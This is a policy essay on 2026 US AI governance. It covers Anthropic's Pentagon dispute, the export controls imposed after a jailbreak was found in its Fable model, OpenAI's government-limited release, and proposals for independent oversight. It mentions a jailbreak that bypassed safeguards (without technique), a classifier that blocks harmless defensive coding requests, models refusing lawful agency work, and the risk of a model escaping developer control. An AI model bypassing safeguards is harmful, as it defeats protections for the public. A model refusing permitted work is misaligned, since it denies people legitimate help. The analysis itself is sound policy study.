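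On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its lawyers argued that the decision gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would grant the request. In three major cases since 2018, the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive.

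If the September ruling stands, binding itself will be riskier for a lab, because a stronger commitment will give the government a better legal case for excluding the lab. A contract term lasts only until both sides agree to delete it, so a lab could make a restriction more credible by training its models to refuse the forbidden task. That resembles what happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's requests and Anthropic had to fix the problem. But Katsas said the Pentagon could reasonably fear a model trained to refuse lawful military work.

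### What the refusal achieved

Anthropic's promise is easier to believe because keeping it was expensive. Suppose, as in an earlier example, an outsider thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a lab takes safety seriously. Almost any lab will say it opposes mass surveillance. If 90 percent of serious labs and 80 percent of the others say so, hearing a lab say it raises the estimate only to 63 percent. But if half of serious labs and only 5 percent of the others would hold to that position when the president threatened them with billions in losses, seeing a lab do so raises the estimate from 60 to 94 percent.

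Those numbers are invented, and the real increase should be smaller. Anthropic gained users and admirers by refusing, and it may have feared a staff revolt if it gave in. Three days before Trump's post, it had also dropped its promise to pause training, so its firmness about military use is weak evidence about whether it will keep its other commitments.

Anthropic's refusal may not have prevented the uses it objected to. The Pentagon replaced Anthropic with a company whose weapons restriction is narrower, and the Pentagon can now develop whatever that restriction allows. Nobody has shown publicly that the military wanted to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, or that it has since used another model that way. Both are hard to establish because the work is secret.

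But Amodei's public objection may have improved OpenAI's contract and won Americans some of the protection he wanted, even though Anthropic had lost the contract. OpenAI added the language on purchased data four days after Amodei drew attention to the gap, while critics were attacking its deal. OpenAI said it wanted to make its principles clearer, and it might have done so anyway.

A quiet refusal would probably not have made Anthropic's promise more credible, because outsiders can't tell a lab that refuses in private from one that has given in. But it might have done the company less harm. The California judge thought that officials had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and might have accepted a deal once they had made an example of the company. A lab that refuses in private may therefore keep both its restriction and its contract.

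The punishment was also a warning to other companies. Trade groups told the California court that their members feared similar treatment, and a smaller lab might not survive losses that Anthropic could absorb. But a threat gives a lab a reason to break its promise only if the lab expects to escape punishment by doing so, and the government's lawyers may have weakened that expectation. They argued in court that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of the contract, which the judge took as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have spared the company.

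## Whether favor shields a lab when the executive acts: the release controls of June 2026

In February the Pentagon punished Anthropic for insisting on two restrictions. On June 12 the Commerce Department forced the company to withdraw its most powerful models, this time because officials thought the models' safeguards were too weak. Thirteen days later, news broke that the White House had asked OpenAI to hold back a model of similar power. If favor makes officials lenient about dangerous releases, they should have treated OpenAI, whose president was a major Trump donor, more leniently than Anthropic.

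### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organizations, so they could repair their own software before attackers struck.

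Security officials already distrusted Anthropic. The company had given the government a list of 111 organizations that would get access to Mythos, and the administration approved it. Anthropic then added about 50 more. The additions included a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China, and Anthropic ended its access when the government asked. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

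Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a *jailbreak* (a way around a model's safeguards) in Fable. Amazon told Anthropic about it. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning.

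At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national. Export rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered even a Canadian engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

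Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department privately tell a single company that it needs a license. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), officials had never used export controls this way against an AI model. The formal reason was a risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence services, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. He denied that a phone call had prompted the decision.

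### Whether Anthropic refused

David Sacks, who still advised the administration, wrote that officials had asked Dario Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused." Officials said they spent about 24 hours trying to persuade the company, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. Bessent reportedly told Amodei, "You're making the wrong decision."

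People close to Anthropic gave a different account. They said officials called at about 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, without explaining the threat. The government had known the release date, and they said it had also tested Fable and approved its release. A person quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026) said Anthropic was willing to discuss the problem.

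The two sides agree that officials wanted the models offline and that Anthropic kept them running until it received an order. They disagree about how much warning Anthropic had and whether it also refused to make repairs. Anthropic's eventual repair took more than two weeks, so the company could hardly have fixed the problem in 90 minutes, though it could have switched the models off while it worked.

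Anthropic kept them on because it thought the jailbreak was minor. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws as Fable had in Amazon's tests. Since Kimi K2.7 could find them, keeping foreigners away from Fable would not have kept this ability from China. Several officials also told reporters that Amazon's document was misleading because GPT-5.5 could do the same things.

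The administration had a reasonable answer. Unlike GPT-5.5, Fable has Mythos's hacking skills, so anyone who gets around some of its safeguards might next get around the rest and gain access to those skills. Anthropic replied that it deliberately sets Fable's safeguards to block many requests that are probably harmless, and that this jailbreak had unblocked only requests of that kind.

Anthropic's tests are strong evidence that this particular jailbreak did little harm, but they are less reassuring about the next one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that someone will probably eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, one that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. Officials could reasonably worry about that. But every lab has the same weakness, and a rule against releasing any model that someone might jailbreak would stop almost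 all releases.

Anthropic had also made much of the case against itself by describing Mythos as too dangerous for the public. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus as saying, "Eventually a government takes you at your word." If two labs build equally dangerous models and only one describes the danger in public, officials may restrict only that lab. Other labs then have a reason to say less, even if they have promised to disclose what their models can do.

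Officials insisted that the order was unrelated to the Pentagon dispute, but several of their complaints concerned Anthropic's manner. One told Axios, "They screwed us," after some colleagues had argued for giving the company another chance. A person familiar with the administration's thinking said the solution might be a change of attitude that left everyone feeling "safe, secure and happy", according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Officials also disliked Anthropic's choice of an outside security expert, whom they considered a "radical Democrat". Goodwill might therefore have helped Anthropic get officials to consider its technical argument, even if their fear of Mythos was genuine.

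### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick first eased the controls on June 26, when he let Anthropic give Mythos to its own foreign employees and to a list of more than 100 American companies and agencies, but kept the restrictions on Fable. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and the public could use Fable again the next day.

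Anthropic published four commitments to the government on June 30:

- **Early access.** Officials may test models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, before a broad release. Anthropic's technical staff will help them.
- **Information about misuse.** Anthropic will quickly investigate serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify the government and share its new safeguards for testing.
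- **Resources for research.** The company will create teams to work on the government's priorities and provide computing power for government tests.
- **A common standard.** It will work with officials and other labs on a voluntary standard for security and testing.

Anthropic also trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that checks requests to Fable and blocks those that look dangerous. In more than 99 percent of cases, it stops the technique that Amazon found. When it blocks a request, the older and weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead.

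The classifier also blocks more harmless requests, especially in routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't publish how many. If, for example, users sent Fable 10 million coding requests a day and the classifier wrongly blocked one more in every 200, 50,000 more harmless requests a day would go to the weaker model. A programmer checking a hospital's software for flaws might get a worse answer because the request resembled an attack.

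Anthropic says the behavior its classifier now blocks was ordinary defensive work. If that is right, the classifier made defenders' jobs harder and added little safety. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that some security professionals had complained about Fable's safeguards even before the change. Anthropic also says the government's own testing center considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

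This drawback may shrink. In August, Anthropic adjusted Fable's separate biology safeguards and cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 percent, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company has promised similar refinements to the cybersecurity classifier. But Anthropic has reason to be slow about loosening that classifier, which allowed it to restore its best product after losing it for 18 days.

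### A promise made under pressure

A company can make a useful promise for bad reasons. If government testers find a serious flaw in Anthropic's next model before its release, the public is safer whether or not Anthropic invited them willingly. But the company had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, so part of the first commitment continued an existing practice. The promises to share new safeguards and provide computing power seem to add more.

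Pressure can also make a promise more credible, because the government has shown what it will do to a lab that displeases it. Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion, had confidentially filed to go public. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) points out that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the share sale. A company with such a sale ahead of it is unlikely to break a promise to Lutnick lightly.

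But his letter weakened the incentive it created. He reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed, so Anthropic could keep its word and still face the controls again. Such unpredictable punishment is a poor way to enforce a promise. To use invented numbers, suppose restored controls would cost Anthropic 200, and officials would restore them with a 60 percent chance after a breach and a 10 percent chance otherwise. A breach then raises the expected cost by 100. If the chance without a breach is 40 percent, a breach raises the expected cost by only 40.

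It is also hard to tell exactly what Anthropic agreed to do. Lutnick's letter mentions three commitments: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, notes that the specific terms remain undisclosed. If Anthropic gave government researchers less computing power than they wanted, nobody outside could tell whether it had broken the agreement. The letter also includes no criteria for restoring the controls and no right to a hearing or an appeal.

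Anthropic owes these commitments to the government. A commerce secretary who wanted a quick release could therefore waive the early tests, and a bank that relied on them would have no right to object. The bank could criticize Anthropic for not doing what it publicly announced, so some of the company's reputation is at stake. But much of what Anthropic promised will happen in private. Outsiders can see whether the labs publish a common standard, but not whether Anthropic took a day or a month to report a jailbreak.

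One proposal could leave less to officials' discretion. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would measure four things:

- how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone could turn it into an attack
- how easily someone could find it

If Anthropic's evidence is right, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on how much it adds to existing tools. Officials could dispute the score, but they would have to explain which part was wrong. A person familiar with the dispute told Axios that such a scale might have prevented the export controls. The scale would add more credibility if someone other than the labs and the administration did the scoring.

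### OpenAI's turn

OpenAI had been discussing its next model, GPT-5.6, with the administration since before Anthropic's models went offline. On June 17, Sam Altman sat beside Trump at the G7 summit in France, while Amodei sat across the table. A week later, Altman spoke with Lutnick about the model. On June 25, Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners, and that the government had never before asked an American lab to restrict a model ahead of its release.

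OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it released GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company limited the release at the government's request and that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". It also says the model did not reach the critical level of cyber danger in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI had its own reasons for caution, but it made clear it would have preferred a different kind of release, so the delay is weak evidence of its own restraint.

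After more government tests and meetings, OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9. A White House official denied having cleared it and said, "No such permission is required or granted," according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Trump's June 2 executive order had ruled out mandatory licensing. But a week before the release, Lutnick had written that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports. Kessler later told Congress that labs now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. Although OpenAI had a legal right to refuse the request, it had good reason to fear doing so.

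### What the two cases can show

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Relations with the administration | In court against the Pentagon | Friendly; its president was a major donor |
| When officials intervened | Three days after release | Before release |
| How they intervened | A legal order with threatened penalties | A request |
| Access during the restrictions | None for two weeks, then Mythos for more than 100 organizations | About 20 partners |
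| Return or release to the public | July 1 | July 9 |

Brockman's donation and Altman's easy access to Trump did not exempt OpenAI from the release controls, and the company delayed its most important product by almost two weeks. This counts against a simple version of the erosion argument, in which officials let a friendly lab release whatever it likes. The case doesn't show that the delay made anyone safer, because the government did not publish its test results or the standard GPT-5.6 had to meet.

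OpenAI got gentler treatment, and favor is one possible reason. It received a request instead of an order, and no official publicly accused it of recklessness. But officials did not need to order a company that was already cooperating, and OpenAI had just seen what happened to a lab that argued. It also had less to lose by waiting. Withdrawing Fable interrupted the work of people already using it, whereas most of OpenAI's customers kept using GPT-5.5.

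Besides politics, one difference between the OpenAI and Anthropic cases is that Amazon's report arrived after Fable was on sale, when officials could no longer solve the problem with a quiet delay. OpenAI's early talks with officials distinguish the cases less clearly, because Anthropic had also warned the government about its release and let it test the model.

There is some evidence that officials applied the same standard to both labs. On June 13, before anyone had publicly linked GPT-5.6 to the dispute, an administration official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. Less than two weeks later the government intervened over GPT-5.6, because of its "Mythos-like" capability, according to a person familiar with the matter. If the administration had wanted only to hurt Anthropic, it would have had little reason to delay OpenAI, Anthropic's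 rival. But it might have restricted OpenAI partly to avoid looking vindictive.

The events of June 2026 still did not show how officials treat a favored lab that refuses to comply, or an unfavored lab that cooperates from the start. Without such cases, nobody can separate the effect of donations from those of timing, earlier disputes and willingness to comply.

### Walking on eggshells

Afterward, labs wanted clearer rules but feared that pressing the White House too hard for them could bring export controls. "It feels like they're walking on eggshells a little bit," one adviser to major labs told Politico, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026). That fear makes it harder to write a precise safety commitment. A lab that doesn't know which jailbreaks will alarm officials can't promise to fix those within a week, and it may not want to draw attention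 by asking.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute worried about "politically unfavored actors" suddenly having to pull their models from the global market late on a Friday. He called the government's plan to vet advanced models "not voluntary at all". His concern holds even without proof that officials targeted Anthropic for political reasons. If officials can act through a private letter to one company, without publishing a standard, other labs can't rule out a political motive, so they have reason to seek the government's goodwill.

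The episode also gave companies a way to hurt one another. A company that finds a modest flaw in a rival's model can report it to the lab, or take it to an official who already dislikes the lab. Amazon had little obvious reason to damage Anthropic, in which it had invested at least $13 billion, and Jassy told Bessent that other labs' models worried him too. A direct competitor would have stronger reasons to exaggerate. Researchers may also report fewer flaws because they don't want to cause a shutdown. Herrera and Nolan reported that some Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched".

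Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, took a position between the administration and its critics. On the night of the order, he said he couldn't tell whether it was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme hawkishness about national security. Two weeks later he called the administration's concerns "100 percent legitimate" but thought officials were "likely overreacting". He was about to join OpenAI, so he had an interest in lighter controls, but his judgment fits the evidence fairly well. Mythos's capabilities were dangerous enough to justify close testing, but Amazon's jailbreak was a weak reason to withdraw a model worldwide.

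Altman was more positive. On June 26 he had written that the process wasn't quite what OpenAI considered "optimal". After the company announced the public release, he told CNBC, "I thought it was a very productive process," according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. He may have meant it, since OpenAI got its release in about two weeks. But he would need the same officials' cooperation for the next model, so he would probably have praised the process either way.

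Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus for its share sale that its stance on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). Companies list many unlikely risks in prospectuses to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is poor evidence of how much Anthropic feared another order. But Anthropic had told anyone who bought the shares that its safety positions might cost them money, and shareholders who don't share those positions may press it to take less outspoken ones.

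## What happens to independent oversight

Officials and labs settled the disputes of June 2026 largely in private. Outsiders who want to know whether a lab is keeping its safety promises therefore need an independent body to check for them. Five questions help to show how independent such a body is:

- Who appoints its leaders?
- Who pays for it?
- Can it make a lab hand over models and records?
- May it publish what it finds?
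- Who can overrule it?

Suppose a tester finds that a new model could help someone build a biological weapon. If the lab pays the tester, the lab can hire a different one next year. If a cabinet secretary chose the tester's director, the secretary can replace the director. And if the tester may not publish, nobody outside will know about the finding.

### The government's testing center

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its new name in June 2025, he said, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," according to Platformer.

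The center kept testing models anyway. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but not Meta, agreed to let it examine their models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Commerce also renegotiated the center's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect Lutnick's directives and Trump's AI Action Plan.

These agreements are voluntary. If the center reported that a lab's model could help attack power stations, the lab could refuse to hand over its next model, and the center couldn't compel it. Lutnick has far more power over a lab, as Anthropic learned in June, but he can use it without the center's findings and can ignore them.

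The executive branch can also replace the center's director within days. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, reportedly lost the job after four days, and Chris Fall took over. A former employee might go easy on the company, which was a fair reason to want someone else. But Anthropic was in court against the Pentagon at the time, so officials may have replaced Burns simply because they disliked Anthropic.

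The center's operating budget is $15 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the center needs $84 million a year to carry out Trump's Action Plan, Axios reported. Meta alone spent about $19 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026. An underfunded center has to rely on the labs for help. Anthropic, for example, has promised computing power for government tests. This is useful, but the center would be more independent if it could pay for its own computing power.

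The center publishes some of its work, including an evaluation of the Chinese lab DeepSeek. That evaluation was unlikely to embarrass the administration. Findings about American models have been harder to get. The government did not publish its test results for GPT-5.6, and the public learned from Anthropic how highly the center rated Fable's safeguards. Anthropic would have had little reason to disclose a low rating.

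### The order Trump withdrew

On May 21, 2026, Trump was due to sign an executive order that would have let labs submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Officials had spent weeks negotiating the text in response to Anthropic's Mythos. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) describes a fight over who would do the testing. The Commerce Department wanted to keep testing at CAISI, but the intelligence agencies wanted to do it. They had more expertise in hacking and better access to secret information, though they would probably have kept more of their results secret.

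Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they supported the order. Technology executives were already traveling to the ceremony when Trump called it off, saying he didn't want to "get in the way" of America's lead over China.

The accounts of who changed his mind differ:

| Account | Who lobbied Trump | What the labs' leaders did |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn | David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg all called him; others reportedly worked on Vice President Vance's staff | Anthropic and OpenAI favored the order |
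| heise, citing Politico | Sacks persuaded him, though other industry leaders also opposed the order | Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei declined to attend and offered to send representatives |
| 张, citing Politico | Sacks stopped the order with one phone call | Not covered |

heise's *Trump halts key regulation for AI models* describes the three chief executives as having stood Trump up. But skipping a ceremony is weak evidence of opposing an order, especially for Altman and Amodei, whose companies had supported it. The versions in heise and in 张, in *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普：别设AI监管机构*, also aren't independent of each other, because both rely on Politico, whose sources were anonymous.

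All three accounts agree that Sacks helped stop the order, but they leave it uncertain whether Musk and Zuckerberg did too. This matters because both men run labs whose models the agencies would have tested. Musk's xAI had accepted testing by CAISI earlier that month, so if he did call, he was probably objecting to this particular plan.

Sacks left his White House job in March but still attended briefings on the order, where he reportedly indicated he wouldn't oppose it. He later told Trump that voluntary vetting would work like a license and that a future administration could easily make it mandatory. His concern about licensing was reasonable. Five weeks later, OpenAI was holding back GPT-5.6 at the government's request, under a nominally voluntary process. But Sacks made his case to Trump privately, so the officials who wrote the order had no chance to answer him.

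On June 2, Trump signed a new order that ruled out mandatory licensing and gave officials until August 1 to produce a voluntary framework. In *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, Constantin (2026) sees a pattern in which plans for binding review become voluntary after companies talk to the government. The May order doesn't fit that pattern well, because it was already voluntary. The lobbying delayed the order by 12 days and may have helped rule out licensing, but it did not end government testing.

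### Letting the industry regulate itself

In July, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a more formal arrangement, a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). He briefed White House officials on it that summer. FINRA is a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 brokerage firms. The firms pay for it and have representatives on its board, but the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it and reviews changes to its rules.

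The AI version of FINRA would test advanced models before their wide release. FINRA itself offers little guidance on how to do that because it plays almost no part in approving new investment products, according to *消息称扎克伯格与特朗普通话 反对建立全国AI监管机构* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技.

Supporters hope that such a body could attract enough technical experts. Because the labs would pay for it, the White House would also have a harder time cutting its budget than CAISI's. But the labs would have more influence over it than brokers have over FINRA. A single brokerage firm usually pays a tiny share of FINRA's costs, while each lab would supply a fifth of an AI regulator's budget if five labs split it equally. A law requiring the labs to keep paying after a harsh report would do much to protect the regulator.

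Sacks preferred a system of voluntary labels for AI models, based on the Motion Picture Association's film ratings, and said Musk supported it. He compared a government regulator to a motor vehicle office where models would wait in line for approval. On a podcast in August, he argued that Hollywood's standards had prevented more intrusive government intervention. Preventing such intervention may be why the industry would want ratings, but it does not show that ratings would make anyone safer. The labs would control and fund the ratings body, and any lab could ignore it.

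Trump called Zuckerberg in the week of August 17, and they discussed the FINRA proposal. One White House official said Zuckerberg opposed it. According to another person, Zuckerberg did not ask Trump to drop the plan but said its appointees should share Trump's light-touch approach (The News International, *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan*, 2026).

Even the milder version of the call would matter for independence, because Meta wouldn't need to stop a regulator run by people who disliked regulation. Such a regulator might even help Meta by reducing the pressure on Congress to create a stricter one. The proposal survived the call, though, and in September the White House was still considering both models.

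### Access and speed

These calls support the argument that direct access to the president lets company leaders bypass experts. Officials can spend weeks questioning labs and weighing objections, and then one person can persuade the president before anyone replies. According to 张, such conversations have frustrated some senior officials. Trump placed the August call himself, so a company leader on good terms with him may not have to ask to speak with him.

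Hassabis, by contrast, used his access to promote a body that would test his own company's models. Amazon's chief executive also used his access to raise concerns about Fable, and the government restricted it within a day. So access can lead to more oversight as well as less, but either way the outcome depends on whom the president and his officials listen to.

People who defend working with the executive can also point out that it acted much faster than Congress:

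| 2026 | The executive | Congress |
|---|---|---|
| May | Signed three new testing agreements and withdrew the order on model review | Had passed no comprehensive AI safety law |
| June | Signed the new order, imposed export controls on Anthropic and asked OpenAI to limit a release | Two House members released a draft of the Great American AI Act |
| July | Lifted the last controls on Anthropic's models on June 30, just before the month began | House members introduced the FRONTIER Act |
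| September | Signed an accord with technology leaders | House committees had approved 11 AI bills, none of which had reached the floor by September 17 |
| December | Set a deadline for labs to hire outside auditors | Members had put forward three major bills, none of them law |

Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Trump was partly responsible for the delay in Congress. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) linked the lack of agreement to his continuing opposition to regulation.

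Lab leaders' good relations with Trump also probably did not produce the faster action. Mythos had alarmed officials by itself, and Anthropic, which built it, was the lab on the worst terms with them. Because the administration needed no vote, it could start testing quickly, and it can stop just as quickly. Trump ended Biden's testing requirements in his first week back in office. A testing program that depends on officials staying worried is useful in an emergency, but outsiders have little reason to expect it to still be running two years later.

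### California and Europe

California and the European Union both attach legal consequences to labs' safety frameworks, and the US president can't dismiss the officials who enforce those consequences. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework, follow it and report serious safety incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whom Anthropic hired as its global affairs chief, co-wrote the report, so even outside advice on these laws may come from people with ties to the labs.

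The EU's AI Act also places duties on companies that make the most capable models. Its code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how they can meet those duties, including by writing a safety framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but any company that sells its models in Europe has to obey the act, which the European Commission's AI Office enforces.

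| | CAISI | California under SB 53 | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints its leaders? | The Commerce Department | Voters elect the attorney general, who enforces the law | The European Commission |
| Who pays? | The federal government | The state | The EU |
| Can it compel access? | No | It can require reports but cannot demand a model for testing | It can demand documents and test models |
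| What can the public see? | Some evaluations | Labs' frameworks and, from 2027, anonymous summaries of incidents | What the Commission releases under its confidentiality rules |
| Who can overrule it? | The commerce secretary and the White House | Courts, or Congress by overriding the law | EU courts |
| What is the largest fine? | None | $1 million per violation | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

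Europe could fine a lab with $50 billion in annual revenue up to $1.5 billion. California would have to prove 1,500 separate violations to impose the same penalty. The AI Office can also order changes to a model or restrict its sale, so its formal powers are the strongest of the three. But it is less independent of politics than a court, because the Commission also negotiates trade with Washington.

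SB 53 does more to stop a lab from ignoring its framework than from weakening it. A lab may change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and it published both the new version and its reasons. In the first section's inequality, the law raises *p*, the chance of punishment, for breaking a promise that is still in the framework, but it does little to stop a lab from deleting the promise.

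### Overriding the states

In December 2025, the administration ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Trump officials also pressed Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon AI safety bills, Platformer reported. The president can't repeal state laws, so overriding them outright would take an act of Congress.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, it would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish risk frameworks and hire auditors approved by CAISI, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

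The draft Great American AI Act could have displaced three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It would also have let the commerce secretary appoint CAISI's director. The main enforcers of safety duties would then have worked for the president instead of the states.

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the proposal the best yet for a federal framework on frontier AI safety, but thought that as written it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws.

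OpenAI proposed a similar exchange the same week. Congress would copy state laws such as SB 53 into federal law, override the states and strengthen CAISI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). If federal enforcers were lenient with the president's friends, a lab with good relations in Washington would have a reason to prefer the federal law even if its wording were identical to SB 53's.

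There are also better reasons to want one national rule. If 20 states each demanded a different report on the same model, the paperwork would take up time that safety staff could spend on testing. A federal law would also protect people in states that have no AI law. But Congress could get most of these benefits by setting a national minimum and letting states go further.

A coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate for that in September, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). A Senate draft that week would have let the federal government block unsafe models and would have overridden state laws, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). By December, despite the industry's spending and the administration's pressure, none of the three leading bills overrode stronger state laws.

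### Evaluators who need an invitation

Labs also let private evaluators and foreign governments test their models. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found it almost as capable as Mythos, according to Kahn. The US president can't replace the people who run that institute, but a lab can usually decide whether to give it access to a model. The coalition complains in its letter that voluntary transparency commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

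Trump's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31 (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The requirement seems to follow from the accord that technology leaders signed in September, which Trump called only "morally binding". The audits could still give outsiders their first regular look inside several labs, if the auditors can see what they need and publish what they find.

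The labs' money could make evaluators cautious. An evaluator with four clients that each pay $10 million a year would lose a quarter of its revenue if one of them left after a bad report. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would have addressed part of this problem by letting labs pay their evaluators only if the payment was "not contingent on the evaluations' results", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That would stop a lab from withholding this year's fee over a bad report, but the lab could still hire a gentler evaluator next year. A regulator could prevent this by assigning the evaluators and collecting the fees itself.

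Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators who found an imminent danger would have had 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. But Commerce could have blocked a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

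Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this standard might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. He has a point, since Commerce had restricted Fable without meeting any such standard. But Anthropic had just lost its best product for 18 days over a jailbreak it considered minor, so it also had good reason to want limits on the department's power to restrict releases. A lower threshold, combined with a quick appeal to a judge, might have addressed both concerns.

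### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act was based on the June draft. In September, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, called for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), and he then wrote the MONITOR Act. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act.

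| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the regulator? | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Commerce Department |
| Who tests the models? | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the labs |
| What must a lab satisfy? | An evaluation regime with no binding federal safety standards | A license before each release | Government safety standards before internal or public use |
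| Can the government block a model? | Yes | Yes, by refusing a license | Yes, by order of the commerce secretary |
| Can states be stricter? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

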